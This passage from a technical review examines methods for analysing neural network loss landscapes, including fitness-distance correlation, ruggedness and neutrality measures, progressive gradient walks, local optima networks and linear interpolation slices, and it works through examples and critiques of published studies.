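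*Perspective: new insights from loss function landscapes of neural networks*, which uses the same techniques, reports that networks with three hidden layers had considerably more minima than networks with two and roughly the same number of weights. The number of minima also rose as the training set shrank. Removing most of the connections left very few minima, but such networks could learn little. Removing only a few could make the landscape more complicated. Deliberately mislabelling some training examples made the minima differ more in how well they classified new data, so it mattered more which one a search reached.

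## Statistical samples of the weight space

Mehta and colleagues could list nearly every minimum of the XOR landscape because their largest network had 32 weights. This is impractical for networks with many more weights, so researchers compute the loss at a sample of points and estimate the landscape's properties from those. Some choose the points at random, without regard to the slope, while others train a network many times and study only the points where training stops.

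### Uniform samples and random walks

Uniform sampling requires a box, for example all settings in which every weight lies between −1 and 1, and draws each weight independently from that range. With many weights, the points lie in a thin shell around the origin. With 341 weights, their distance from the origin is about 10.7, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Almost no samples fall near the centre of the box, where training starts, because the chance that every weight is within 0.1 of zero is 10⁻³⁴¹.

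Random walks can show how the loss changes along a path, which uniform points can't because they have no order. In a simple random walk, each step changes every weight by a random amount between −ε and ε. The steps partly cancel, so the walk stays near its start. Katherine Malan and Andries Engelbrecht designed a progressive random walk to cover more of the space. It first picks a random direction, up or down, for each weight, then at each step moves the weight in that direction by a random amount between 0 and ε. If ε is 1% of the width of the box, this walk crosses the box in about 200 steps.

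In a third version, the Manhattan walk, each step changes one randomly chosen weight by exactly ε, which makes slopes easy to compute. But in a network with 341 weights, a Manhattan walk of 1,000 steps changes each weight only about three times, so it covers about 3% of each weight's range.

### Fitness-distance correlation

Fitness-distance correlation measures whether the loss tends to fall as one gets closer to the best point. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, introduced it in 1995 to predict which problems genetic algorithms would find hard. For a sample of points with losses gᵢ and distances dᵢ to the nearest global optimum, it is

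FDC = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(dᵢ − d̄) / √( Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² ),

where ḡ and d̄ are the averages. For a loss, a value near 1 means that the landscape guides a search well, 0 means that it gives no guidance, and a negative value means that it is deceptive. Because the global optimum of a network is usually unknown, Malan and Engelbrecht measure distances to the best point in the sample instead.

Suppose five points have distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the best one, and losses 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The average distance is 2 and the average loss is 3. The products of the deviations are 4, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for both distance and loss. The correlation between distance and loss is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8.

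If the losses are instead 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the loss falls steadily with distance across every point except the best one, which makes the landscape as deceptive as possible. Those four points alone would give a correlation of −1. But the correlation of all five is 0, because the best point always has the lowest loss and a distance of zero, which raises the correlation.

This matters more as the number of weights grows. Take a plain slope, which any downhill search can follow, and draw 1,000 uniform points from the box between −1 and 1. The best point lies about 3.2 standard deviations further down the slope than the average. In all other directions its position is random, and the distance to it depends mostly on those directions. Compare this with pure noise, where the loss at each point is an independent random number. The correlations come out roughly as follows:

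| Weights | Plain slope | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 341 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 weights, the measure gives nearly the same score to the easiest possible landscape and to one with no structure. This is because nearly all the distances are the same, and most of the score comes from the best point itself.

*Fitness Distance Correlation of Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Gallagher, 2001) proposed network training as a continuous test problem scalable to any size, an idea that later benchmark suites adopted. It uses a teacher network and a student network, as Safran and Shamir do, so that the teacher's weights are a known global minimum for the student. According to Bosman, Gallagher's analysis also pointed to large plateaus.

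Even when one global minimum is known, its symmetric copies can distort the fitness-distance correlation. In the two-weight network with two training examples, suppose (1.146, 0.612) is the known solution. The mirror solution also has zero loss but lies 2.6 away from it, so sample points near the mirror solution count as evidence that the landscape is deceptive. Jones and Forrest's original definition avoids this by measuring distance to the nearest global optimum, but a network with ten tanh units has billions of them.

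### Ruggedness, slope and neutrality

Malan and Engelbrecht's measure of ruggedness turns a random walk into a string of symbols. Each step counts as down, level or up, where "level" means that the loss changed by no more than some threshold. Two successive symbols can differ in six ways, such as down then up. If P(pq) is the share of successive pairs that read p and then q, the ruggedness is

H = −Σ P(pq) log₆ P(pq), summed over all pairs with p ≠ q,

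at whichever threshold makes it largest. A walk that goes steadily downhill scores 0, and one in which all six changes are equally common scores 1. For steepness, Malan and Engelbrecht take the average and the standard deviation of the slope along a Manhattan walk, ignoring its sign.

Aardt, Bosman and Malan (2017), in *Characterising neutrality in neural network error landscapes*, proposed two measures of flatness. They rescale the losses along a progressive walk to run from 0 to 1 and look at every set of three consecutive points. A triple is neutral if its highest and lowest losses differ by at most a threshold ξ, which they set to 10⁻⁸. Then

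M1 = (number of neutral triples) / (number of triples),

M2 = (length of the longest unbroken run of neutral triples) / (number of triples).

For example, a walk with losses 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has six triples. The first, second and fifth are neutral, so M1 is 3/6 = 0.5. The longest run of neutral triples is two, so M2 is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. M1 estimates how much of the landscape is flat, and M2 estimates how far the largest flat stretch extends.

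Whether a region counts as flat depends on the threshold. In the two-weight network with one training example, when a = −1, the loss changes by only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ as w goes from 11 to 13. Under M1, this would count as neutral, although the loss still slopes slightly, as it does on the plateaus that led to the dispute over XOR.

### How results depend on the box

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2016), in *Search space boundaries in neural network error landscape analysis*, tested how much such measurements depend on the boundaries of the sampled region. They used networks with sigmoid units, whose activation function is S-shaped like tanh but has outputs between 0 and 1. The networks were for four small classification problems, with 35 weights for iris flowers, 81 for diabetes, 150 for glass fragments and 341 for heart disease.

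To decide how large a box of weights to sample, Bosman and her colleagues first trained each network 30 times with stochastic gradient descent. All runs started with weights between −1 and 1, but the final weights extended to about ±15. In earlier work, particle swarms had produced weights as large as ±200 on the iris problem. The researchers therefore tried boxes from −N to N, and others from 0 to N, with N ranging from 0.001 to 1,000 in powers of ten. They took ten samples per weight, with 1,000 points each, and repeated everything 30 times.

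For N up to 0.1, ruggedness was low, between 0.2 and 0.3, and Aardt and colleagues later found a lot of neutrality there. Between N = 0.1 and N = 1, the ruggedness measured with large steps jumped to above 0.5 on all four problems, and the fitness-distance correlation dropped sharply on most of them. From N = 10 upwards, neutrality rose again because large weights saturate the units. Boxes with only positive weights gave inconsistent results. Such boxes exclude more than symmetric copies, because flipping a unit's sign reverses all its weights at once, so a unit with one positive and one negative incoming weight has no copy in the box.

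Correlations also fell as the number of weights grew. Bosman takes this as a sign that larger problems are harder to search, but the correlation for a plain slope falls the same way. She says that the regions that scored as more searchable were simply flatter.

In every network, the standard deviation of the slope exceeded the average, and the gap widened with the number of weights, even in the smallest box. She interprets this as a staircase, with flat levels and sudden jumps between them. But when all weights are below 0.001, a sigmoid network is too close to linear to have jumps, and a smoothly tilted surface would give the same pattern. Near the origin, the 330 weights and biases that feed the hidden units of the heart network have slopes of almost zero, because the outgoing weights they act through are almost zero. Each of the ten outgoing weights has about half the slope of the output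 bias, because each hidden unit outputs about 0.5. On a walk that changes one weight at a time, the standard deviation of the slope is then 5.7 times the average. For the 35-weight iris network, the same calculation gives 1.3. There may still be jumps farther out, where units do saturate.

No sampling box is large enough to contain everything of interest. Kordos and Duch, in *On Some Factors Influencing MLP Error Surface*, described starfish-shaped landscapes whose ravines run outwards and often have their lowest point at infinity. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, explain one way this happens. In the channels they found, the loss falls extremely slowly as the outgoing weights of two units grow towards plus and minus infinity and their incoming weights become equal.

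The reason is that the difference between two nearly identical units, multiplied by a huge number, is a derivative. If the outgoing weights are c and −c and the incoming weights are w + v/c and w, the pair contributes

c·σ((w + v/c)·x) − c·σ(w·x),

which approaches (v·x)σ′(w·x) as c grows. For tanh with w = v = x = 1, this is 0.389 at c = 10 and 0.417 at c = 100, and the limit is 0.420. If the data call for the limit, every increase in c lowers the loss a little, and no finite setting is the best. A sample from any box misses the end of such a channel, and a training run inside it can look as if it has arrived at a flat minimum.

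### Checking the measures against real searches

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Weight-Elimination Neural Networks*, asked whether the measures could help to choose the settings of a penalty. Weight elimination adds

λ Σ (w²/w₀²) / (1 + w²/w₀²), summed over all weights w,

to the loss. With w₀ = 0.01, a weight of 0.1 costs 0.99λ, a weight of 0.01 costs 0.5λ and a weight of 0.001 costs 0.01λ. The sum is therefore roughly λ times the number of weights that aren't close to zero. In each direction, the penalty alone is a plateau with a narrow well at zero.

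They tried 195 combinations of λ and w₀ on the iris, diabetes and glass problems, sampling weights from the box between −1 and 1. As λ grew, the average slope fell, but the standard deviation of the slopes rose. Ruggedness was highest with w₀ around 0.01, and fitness-distance correlation was highest when both λ and w₀ were large. They then trained the networks 30 times with each combination.

Training went best with w₀ between 0.001 and 0.01, where the landscape was close to its most rugged, and a large λ generally made the results worse. So gradient descent did not do well in the landscapes that scored as most searchable. Bosman and colleagues interpret ruggedness here as information that helps the search. A simpler explanation is that the random points were in the wrong place. A weight sampled from that box has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, so a random setting of the 150-weight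 glass network has on average 1.5 weights in their wells, whereas the penalty is meant to move many of them there. Bosman and colleagues advise starting with w₀ near 0.01 and trying λ from 0.001 to 0.1, which rests on the training runs as much as on the landscape measures.

*A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi, 2020) reported more encouraging results on a different kind of landscape. Each point is a design for an image-recognition network together with its training settings, and its value is the network's loss after eight passes through the training data. Three kinds of mutation lead from one point to a neighbouring one, by changing the learning settings, the parameters of a layer, or the topology (by adding or removing layers).

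They made walks of 30 steps, each time moving to the best of three random neighbours. They then computed the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the loss at one step and the loss k steps later, for k from 1 to 4. Values above 0.15 counted as smooth. On four image data sets, the autocorrelation broadly agreed with how the evolutionary search went. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing the learning settings gave a smooth landscape and a search that improved steadily, while changing the topology gave low autocorrelation and a search that mostly got worse.

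The entropy measure did less well. On the two easiest data sets, it rated parameter mutations as slightly more rugged than topology mutations, although topology mutations made the search harder. The evidence is also thin, with ten walks and ten searches for each combination. The walks selected for low loss, which may be one reason they predicted the search better than random points in weight space do.

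### Where a thousand training runs end

Random points rarely have a low loss, so they reveal little about minima. A walk guided by the gradient can reach regions of lower loss. *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019) uses such walks to study the number of basins. An older approach is to train a network many times from random starts and study the end points, which form a sample of minima weighted by the size of their basins.

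Gallagher, Downs and Wood (1998), in *Ultrametric Structure in Autoencoder Error Surfaces*, did this for encoder networks, which have to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer that is usually narrower. Their networks had 4 or 8 inputs, tanh units, and between one hidden unit and as many hidden units as inputs. For each network they collected 1,000 end points, each after 30,000 passes through the data. They called these points "apparent minima" because a training run that has almost stopped may be at a minimum or on a plateau. They then flipped the signs of hidden units and reordered them so that only one of each set of symmetric copies remained.

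In many of the networks, most of the 1,000 end points had one of a few loss values. More runs ended near zero loss as hidden units were added, which fits the later experiments with extra student units. The end points of the smallest networks formed tight clusters in weight space. In many of the other networks, the end points were scattered widely but still shared a few loss values, which Gallagher and colleagues took as a sign of a staircase-like surface.

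They also found a nested pattern in the distances. A set of distances is ultrametric if, for any three points a, b and c,

d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)).

Every triangle then has two equal longest sides, or three equal sides. Distances in a family tree follow this pattern, since two siblings are equally far from any cousin. To measure how closely the end points fit it, Gallagher and colleagues drew random triangles and computed the rank correlation between the two longest sides. The correlation was low for the random starting points, rose quickly during training, and reached 0.93 for the network with 4 inputs and one hidden unit. *Multi-layer Perceptron Error Surfaces* (Gallagher, 2000) found the same structure in several practical networks.

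The pattern suggests valleys within valleys, as in spin glasses. Gallagher and colleagues proposed trying simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts uphill moves, because it seems to work well on such landscapes. But the end points would also look nested, even without nested valleys, if the weights in different runs grew outwards at very different speeds. For example, three points at distances 1, 10 and 100 from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other, are 10.05, 100.0 and 100.5 apart, so they form an almost perfectly ultrametric triangle. This explanation is plausible because the end points in the smallest network were spread over hundreds of units.

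### How much of the weight space is good

For classification into two classes, the share of a box that consists of good solutions can be partly worked out without an experiment. Any setting of the weights gives n training examples exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, so the labellings' shares of the box add up to 1 and average 2⁻ⁿ. This holds for any network and any number of weights. For 16 examples with random labels, about one setting in 65,536 classifies them all correctly. Labels that follow a simple rule can have a much larger share.

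In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained networks by "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random repeatedly until a setting classifies every training example correctly. This is feasible only for small training sets, but on those the resulting networks classified new examples about as well as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that most solutions in the sampled region perform well on new data, and that gradient descent contributes less to that performance than is often assumed.

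Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein qualified this in 2024. They compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with randomly sampled networks that also fit the training data. Wider layers helped the trained networks do better on new data, but not the random ones. Adding layers made both worse. So the similarity between typical solutions and trained ones depends on the architecture, and it may not hold for the very wide networks that people use.

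Random guessing is impractical for larger data sets, since even with 200 random labels, only a share of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of weight settings fits them all. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, therefore used hybrid Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient but corrects for it. The method gives the weights a random push, lets them move like a ball rolling without friction over the landscape, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that depends on a temperature T. In the long run it should visit each setting with a frequency proportional to e^(−U/T), where U is the loss plus a small penalty on large weights, so at low temperatures it should visit mostly solutions.

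The network had 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units, each connected to its own 20 inputs, with fixed outgoing weights. It therefore had 1,000 trainable weights, and reordering the hidden units did not produce equivalent copies of a solution. The inputs and labels were random. With 1,800 examples, about the most that gradient descent could fit, the sampler got stuck at low temperatures. Points from the same run stayed almost identical, while points from runs with different starts had a cosine similarity of about 0.63. Solutions exist for up to about 2,650 examples, well beyond the number gradient descent could fit.

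With 200 examples, the sampler moved freely, and runs from different starts covered the same region. Yet the share of the box that fits 200 random labels is already far too small to find by guessing, so the rarity of solutions is a poor guide to how hard they are to reach. Zambon and colleagues describe the low-loss region in the harder case as spiky, with gradient descent's solutions on the spikes and a narrow, denser region in the middle. Preliminary tests on real, correlated data gave similar results.

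## Gradient-guided walks and the number of basins

The progressive gradient walk is a compromise between random sampling and training. It follows the slope downhill in steps of random size and does not stop where the landscape is flat, so it mostly samples regions of low loss. Anna Bosman, Andries Engelbrecht and Mardé Helbig used it to estimate how many basins a landscape has and how that number depends on the network's design.

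### How the walk works

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2023), in *Empirical Loss Landscape Analysis of Neural Network Activation Functions*, give the clearest account of the procedure.

1. Start at a random point, with every weight between −1 and 1 or, in a second version, between −10 and 10.
2. Compute the gradient, which has one slope per weight.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope. A weight with a positive slope will go down, and any other weight will go up.
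4. For each weight, draw a random number between 0 and ε, and move the weight by that amount in its direction.
5. Record the loss and the length of the gradient, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In the two-weight network with one training example, at w = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the slopes are about −0.13 for w and −0.38 for a, so gradient descent would move a three times as far as w. The walk increases both by the same amount on average. Like Adam, it moves weights with small slopes about as fast as weights with large ones. The walk is therefore itself a kind of training algorithm, although Bosman and her colleagues wanted a sample that didn't reflect the behaviour of any particular one.

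Small-step walks had an ε of 1% of the starting range and ran for 1,000 steps, while large-step walks had an ε of 10% and ran for 100. Walks could leave the starting range. The studies of loss and activation functions used ten walks per weight, or 90 for the 9-weight XOR network. The study of width and depth used two per weight, or only 18 for the same network.

Because the steps never shrink, a walk can't come to rest at the bottom of a basin. In a bowl with a curvature of 1 in every direction, each weight ends up varying around its best value with a standard deviation of ε/√6. With m weights, the walk stays about ε√(m/6) from the minimum, and the gradient there has the same length. For ε = 0.02, this distance is 0.02 with 9 weights and 0.73 with 7,960, the number in the MNIST network that Bosman and colleagues used. The same walk therefore locates a minimum quite precisely in a small network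 but much less precisely in a large one.

### Reading a loss-gradient plot

A loss-gradient plot has one dot for every point on every walk, with the loss on the horizontal axis and the length of the gradient on the vertical axis. Wherever the cloud of dots comes down to a gradient of zero, there is a stationary point. Bosman and colleagues refer to these places as attractors. An attractor at zero loss is a global minimum, and one at a higher loss can be a local minimum, a saddle or a maximum. The eigenvalues of the Hessian at nearby dots show which, unless some of them are zero. (Two of the papers contain misprints here. The 2019 paper on width and depth prints a step rule that would send the walk uphill, and the 2019 paper on loss functions swaps the eigenvalue signs of minima and maxima.)

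The plot doesn't show where the points are in weight space. For the two-weight network, it would show one attractor at a loss of 0.25, which is the saddle at the origin, and another at zero loss, although the zero-loss points form two separate valleys. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction*, acknowledge that one can't estimate the number of distinct minima from such a plot. It shows how many distinct loss values the walks level off at.

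They also counted how often each walk got stuck. They smoothed the sequence of losses, slid a short window along it, and counted a stretch as stuck if the losses in the window varied less than those of the whole walk. On XOR, small-step walks from the narrower starting range got stuck about twice on average. Most first came down to the worst of the four stationary points and then went on to one of the other three. No walk moved between those three. On the larger problems nearly every walk got stuck exactly once, but that doesn't mean the landscape has only one basin, since a walk trapped in a bad basin also gets stuck once.

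### Wider and deeper networks

Bosman and colleagues studied width and depth using the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs z for a positive input z and e^z − 1 for a negative one. They tested the smallest suitable width, twice that and ten times that, each with one, two and three hidden layers, and used cross-entropy loss.

On XOR with one hidden layer of two units, the small-step walks found four attractors, three of them local minima. With four units they found three, two of them local minima. With 20 units they found only two, and neither counted as a local minimum because neither had all-positive curvature. The pattern was the same with two hidden layers. The number of attractors found depends on the step size, though. In the four-unit network, large-step walks found two rather than three.

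There are probably so few levels because a network that can't fit all four XOR cases has few ways to compromise. If it gives the same output for every case, the best output is 0.5 and the sum of squared errors is 1. If it fits one case and gives the same output for the other three, the best output for those is the average of their targets, and the loss is 2/3. If it fits two cases and gives the same output for the other two, which have different targets, the loss is 1/2. Many different weight settings produce each compromise, and those that produce the same one appear at the same place on the plot.

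Adding hidden layers didn't change the number of attractors on XOR. With two units per layer there were four at every depth, and with four units per layer the large-step walks found two at every depth. But each extra layer raised the largest gradients about tenfold, and the share of points with flat directions grew faster with depth than with width. *Perspective* reports that the number of minima rose with depth when the number of weights stayed about the same. This is compatible with a constant number of attractors, because new minima don't change the plot if they have the same losses as old ones.

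On MNIST, Bosman and colleagues found one main attractor, at zero loss, for every architecture. Computing Hessians would have needed too much memory, so they compared training accuracy at the end of the walks instead. As the width rose from 10 to 100 units per layer, average accuracy rose from 61% to 87% with one hidden layer and from 15% to 91% with three. Guessing gives 10%, so the narrow three-layer network had learned almost nothing.

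These figures come from the coarsest setting, with starting weights of up to ±10 and steps of up to 2 per weight, far larger than in normal training. With small steps from weights between −1 and 1, accuracy didn't generally rise with width. The experiment shows that wide networks tolerate poor starting weights and oversized steps better than narrow ones, but not that width makes the landscape easier to search in general.

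The MNIST result also calls for caution because the walks computed the loss on random batches of 100 images. In the earlier study of loss functions, which used 10 sigmoid units, the small-step walks with cross-entropy reached 99.8% accuracy on training images but only 57% on new ones. This gap suggests that each walk fitted little more than its own batch. If so, the single attractor is a feature of a problem with 100 examples and thousands of weights, where we would expect few obstacles in theory.

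### Cross-entropy and squared error

Sara Solla and co-workers argued in 1988 that squared error has more local minima than cross-entropy, and that cross-entropy has steeper slopes. Bosman and colleagues later compared the two losses on XOR, iris flowers, diabetes, glass fragments, breast cancer, heart disease and MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units.

The walks mostly support this. On XOR, both losses had four attractors when the walks started between −1 and 1. When the walks started between −10 and 10, squared error had six and cross-entropy still had four. On the diabetes and cancer problems, walks from the wider range found three attractors for squared error and one for cross-entropy.

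The slope of each loss at the output explains most of the difference. Let o be the output of a sigmoid unit with total input z, and t the correct answer. The slope with respect to z is 2(o − t)·o(1 − o) for squared error and o − t for cross-entropy. If z = −10 and the correct answer is 1, the unit is confidently wrong, and the slope is about −0.00009 for squared error and −1 for cross-entropy. A network with large weights can therefore be badly wrong about some examples and have almost no slope to correct them under squared error, while under cross-entropy the slope is steepest for those examples. Some of the extra attractors are probably plateaus of this kind, where an optimiser with small steps gets stuck just as it would at a true minimum.

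Bosman and colleagues also concluded that squared error is less prone to overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones), but their accuracy figures don't support this. Across six problems with four settings each, squared error and cross-entropy each had the higher accuracy on new examples in 12 of the 24 comparisons.

### Activation functions

The 2023 study compared tanh, ReLU and ELU on XOR, iris, heart disease and MNIST, using cross-entropy and the same walks as before. All three activation functions gave four attractors on XOR when the walks started between −1 and 1, and one on the larger problems. Bosman and colleagues concluded that the activation function affects the surroundings of the attractors but not their number. With tanh, the walks stayed in whichever minimum they entered. With ReLU, the local minima had saddle points and flat ground around them and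 attracted fewer walks, but large steps made the landscape look much more rugged. ELU had the fewest flat directions.

One can rescale a ReLU unit's weights without changing the loss, so the Hessian at an exact minimum must have at least one zero eigenvalue for every active unit. A ReLU point with all-positive eigenvalues is therefore not exactly at a minimum. The points that the walks recorded as convex minima were on slopes near minima, so the finding that ReLU has the "most convex" landscape is about those slopes.

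The conclusion about the number of basins can't hold for every activation function. A leaky ReLU outputs z for positive inputs and αz for negative ones. At α = 0 it is the ReLU, and the network has the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found. At α = 1 the network is linear and has none, so they must disappear somewhere in between. *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) studies how the landscape changes as α varies, which researchers had largely neglected.

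On the larger problems, the points split into two clusters, one with low loss and steep gradients and one with higher loss and gentler gradients. Bosman and colleagues interpret these as narrow and wide valleys, respectively. On the iris and heart problems, they measured how many hidden units were stuck on the flat part of their activation function and found more of them in the steep cluster. Some points in that cluster still did well on new data. They explain this by arguing that a network with several such units is in effect a smaller network, which sometimes generalises better.

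### Local optima networks

A local optima network can show whether a search can get from one minimum to a better one, which a loss-gradient plot can't. The network is a graph in which each node is a local optimum and each arrow shows that a random kick followed by a downhill run led from one optimum to another. The idea comes from chemical physics, where researchers drew such graphs for the energy of clusters of atoms, and *Local Optima Networks* (2014) applies it to search problems with discrete choices. The graph records only which moves a search made, not how high the barriers are, unlike the trees that Mehta and colleagues drew for XOR.

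To build a local optima network for a continuous landscape, researchers usually run basin-hopping many times and accept a move only if the new optimum is no worse. Each run ends at an optimum that no kick improves on. The optima from which accepted moves lead to the same end point form a funnel. If there is only one funnel, a long enough search reaches the best optimum from any starting point, but if there are several, whether it does so depends on where it starts.

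The number of funnels depends on the size of the kick. Rastrigin's function in one variable has 63 local minima. If kicks are never larger than 0.05, none of them leaves its basin, so the graph has 63 unconnected nodes, each its own funnel. If kicks can be as large as 1, some kick always reaches the next basin inwards, so the graph has one funnel, ending at zero. Adair, Ochoa and Malan (2019), in *Local Optima Networks*, found this dependence in standard test functions, where very small and very large kicks both made the search worse and broke up the global structure.

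Zhou, Neri and Bai (2024), in *Characterising deep learning loss landscapes with local optima networks*, applied the method to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with about 60,000 weights. They counted the funnels, then varied the data set, the optimiser used for the downhill runs and the strength of the kick. Their main message is that such experimental conditions affect what one concludes about the landscape. In an earlier study, *A Local Optima Network Analysis of the Feedforward Neural Architecture Space* (2022), each node is a network design rather than a weight setting. That study found a single funnel in every case but one.

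A network of LeNet-5's size adds two difficulties. First, a downhill run stops where progress is slow, which need not be an optimum, and different optimisers stop at different places. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares 48 runs of stochastic gradient descent with 48 runs of L-BFGS, which uses estimates of curvature, on each of four networks. The L-BFGS end points were further apart, with higher barriers between them. A graph of the same landscape can therefore look more fragmented when built with one optimiser than with the other.

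The second difficulty is deciding when two end points are the same optimum. In a space of 60,000 dimensions, two runs practically never end at the same weights, so someone has to choose a tolerance for how far apart they can be. Distance doesn't reliably settle this, because a single basin can be very long. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a walk that starts at a trained solution, recomputes the Hessian at every step and tries to keep the loss constant. The walk travelled up to about 20 units from the start. Under a strict tolerance, the points along it would count as many different optima.

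### Why one count falls while the other rises

On XOR, Mehta and colleagues found more minima as the hidden layer grows, while Bosman and colleagues found that attractors disappear. Reordered or sign-flipped copies of the same solution don't explain the conflict, because Mehta and colleagues treated solutions with identical losses as one, so their graphs don't show these copies separately.

The methods differ in how close two losses must be to count as identical. The complete count separated a minimum from a neighbouring transition state although their losses differed by only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. On a plot whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 or beyond, every minimum with a loss near zero falls on the same spot. The penalty on large weights creates many such near-ties. At λ = 10⁻⁶, two networks that both fit XOR, with squared weights summing to 200 and 300, differ in penalty by only 0.0001. Bosman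 and colleagues used no penalty. Without one, a network that classifies everything correctly can always lower its cross-entropy a little by scaling up its outgoing weights, so the attractor at zero loss is a direction in which the loss keeps falling rather than a point.

The single tanh neuron with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 minima, but a loss-gradient plot would show at most 21. The loss at each minimum depends only on how many of the weights, from 0 to 20, are in the worse of their two positions.

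Another difference is that Mehta and colleagues looked for every minimum, however small its basin, whereas a walk finds a minimum only if it enters the basin and the basin is wider than its steps. Theory suggests that this difference matters more as networks grow. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), Daniel Soudry and Elad Hoffer proved in 2017 that the volume of suboptimal minima shrinks exponentially with width. *Do We Really Need Permutations* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Li and co-workers that all suboptimal basins disappear beyond a critical width. So as networks widen, duplicated units add stationary points, but the share of the space that leads to a bad one can fall.

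The XOR findings agree that bad minima become less of a problem with more units, but they differ on the four-unit network. Mehta and colleagues found that from three units upwards, every minimum fits all four cases except the one with all weights at zero. Bosman and colleagues still found two local minima in the four-unit network when they used small steps. Mehta's network uses tanh with a penalty and Bosman's uses ELU without one, and either difference could be responsible. With large steps, one of the attractors vanished, which suggests that at least one of the two local minima was a shallow trap.

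### What each count means for a search

The chance that a single gradient descent run will succeed depends on where the weights start, so it can't be calculated from either count. For the neuron with 20 inputs, the barrier between the two minima of each weight is at about 0.33. If every weight starts between −0.3 and 0.3, gradient descent with small steps always finds the global minimum. If the weights start anywhere between −1 and 1, each has a 66% chance of starting on the right side of its barrier, and only about one run in 3,700 gets all 20 right. The landscape has over a million minima and 21 loss values in both cases.

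The number of distinct loss values is more useful for deciding whether to retrain from a new starting point. If all the attractors that runs reach have nearly the same training loss, as on MNIST, another run is unlikely to lower it. On XOR with two hidden units, where three of the four attractors are bad, restarting is effective and takes little compute.

The number of basins matters to methods that combine candidates, such as genetic algorithms and particle swarms, because combining two good candidates from different basins can produce a useless one. A plot with one attractor does not rule out this problem.

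Because their plots showed a single attractor for most problems, Bosman and colleagues argued that a population-based method should exploit what it has found rather than explore widely, ideally with the gradient as one of its guides. They mention a 2018 master's thesis on particle swarms that also found exploitation more effective in high dimensions. The walks are weaker evidence, because every step used the sign of the slope for every weight. With 7,960 weights, that gives 7,960 correct directions per step, which a method that uses only the loss has to find by trial.

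## Slices and paths between trained networks

A loss-gradient plot shows which loss values a search reaches, but not how the solutions lie relative to one another. Researchers investigate this by computing the loss at points between solutions. A slice is the loss along a fixed straight line or across a fixed plane. Path-finding methods instead bend a curve between two solutions to make the loss along it as low as they can.

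### The line from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, made the simplest kind of slice. They trained a network from starting weights θ₀ to final weights θ₁, then computed the loss at (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ for many values of α between 0 and 1. On MNIST the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. An image network for CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near the start, and in one generative model the line passed through a bad local minimum that training had gone around. They concluded that these tasks are relatively easy, since a single coarse search along the right line would accomplish most of the training.

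That conclusion doesn't carry over to larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the MNIST result and repeated the experiment with VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The number in each name is the number of layers. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, and VGG networks don't. On CIFAR-10 the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line. For ResNet-50 the loss didn't drop at any of the 100 points before the end.

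Frankle also drew lines to the solution from later points in training. On CIFAR-10, barriers appeared on lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560, and for ResNet-50 on lines starting from about step 256 of 112,590. They disappeared again on lines starting after 2,000 steps for ResNet-20, 8,000 for VGG-16 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. The smooth descent from θ₀ may therefore reflect how bad the starting weights are more than the loss landscape that training has to cross.

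A bump in the loss along the straight line between two solutions doesn't prove that they are separate. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this using a linear network with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, while their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.32. Yet the loss stays at zero along the curve w₂ = 1/w₁, which connects the two settings.

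### Plots of a plane

The familiar pictures of loss surfaces as mountain ranges show the loss over a plane in weight space. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) started from trained weights θ*, chose two random directions δ and η, and plotted L(θ* + αδ + βη) over a grid of values of α and β.

For such plots to be comparable, the directions need the right scale. Take a network with one ReLU unit, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, trained on input 1 with correct answer 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. But adding 0.1 to both weights gives outputs of 1.21 and 2.02, and so losses of 0.04 and 1.04. The second minimum looks far steeper only because one of its weights is small. Li and colleagues correct for this with filter normalisation. They take the part d of the random direction that belongs to one unit and rescale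 it to the length of that unit's own incoming weights θ:

d ← (d / ‖d‖) · ‖θ‖.

A step of 0.1 along the normalised direction now changes each weight by 10%. The two networks move to (1.1, 1.1) and (11, 0.11), and both output 1.21.

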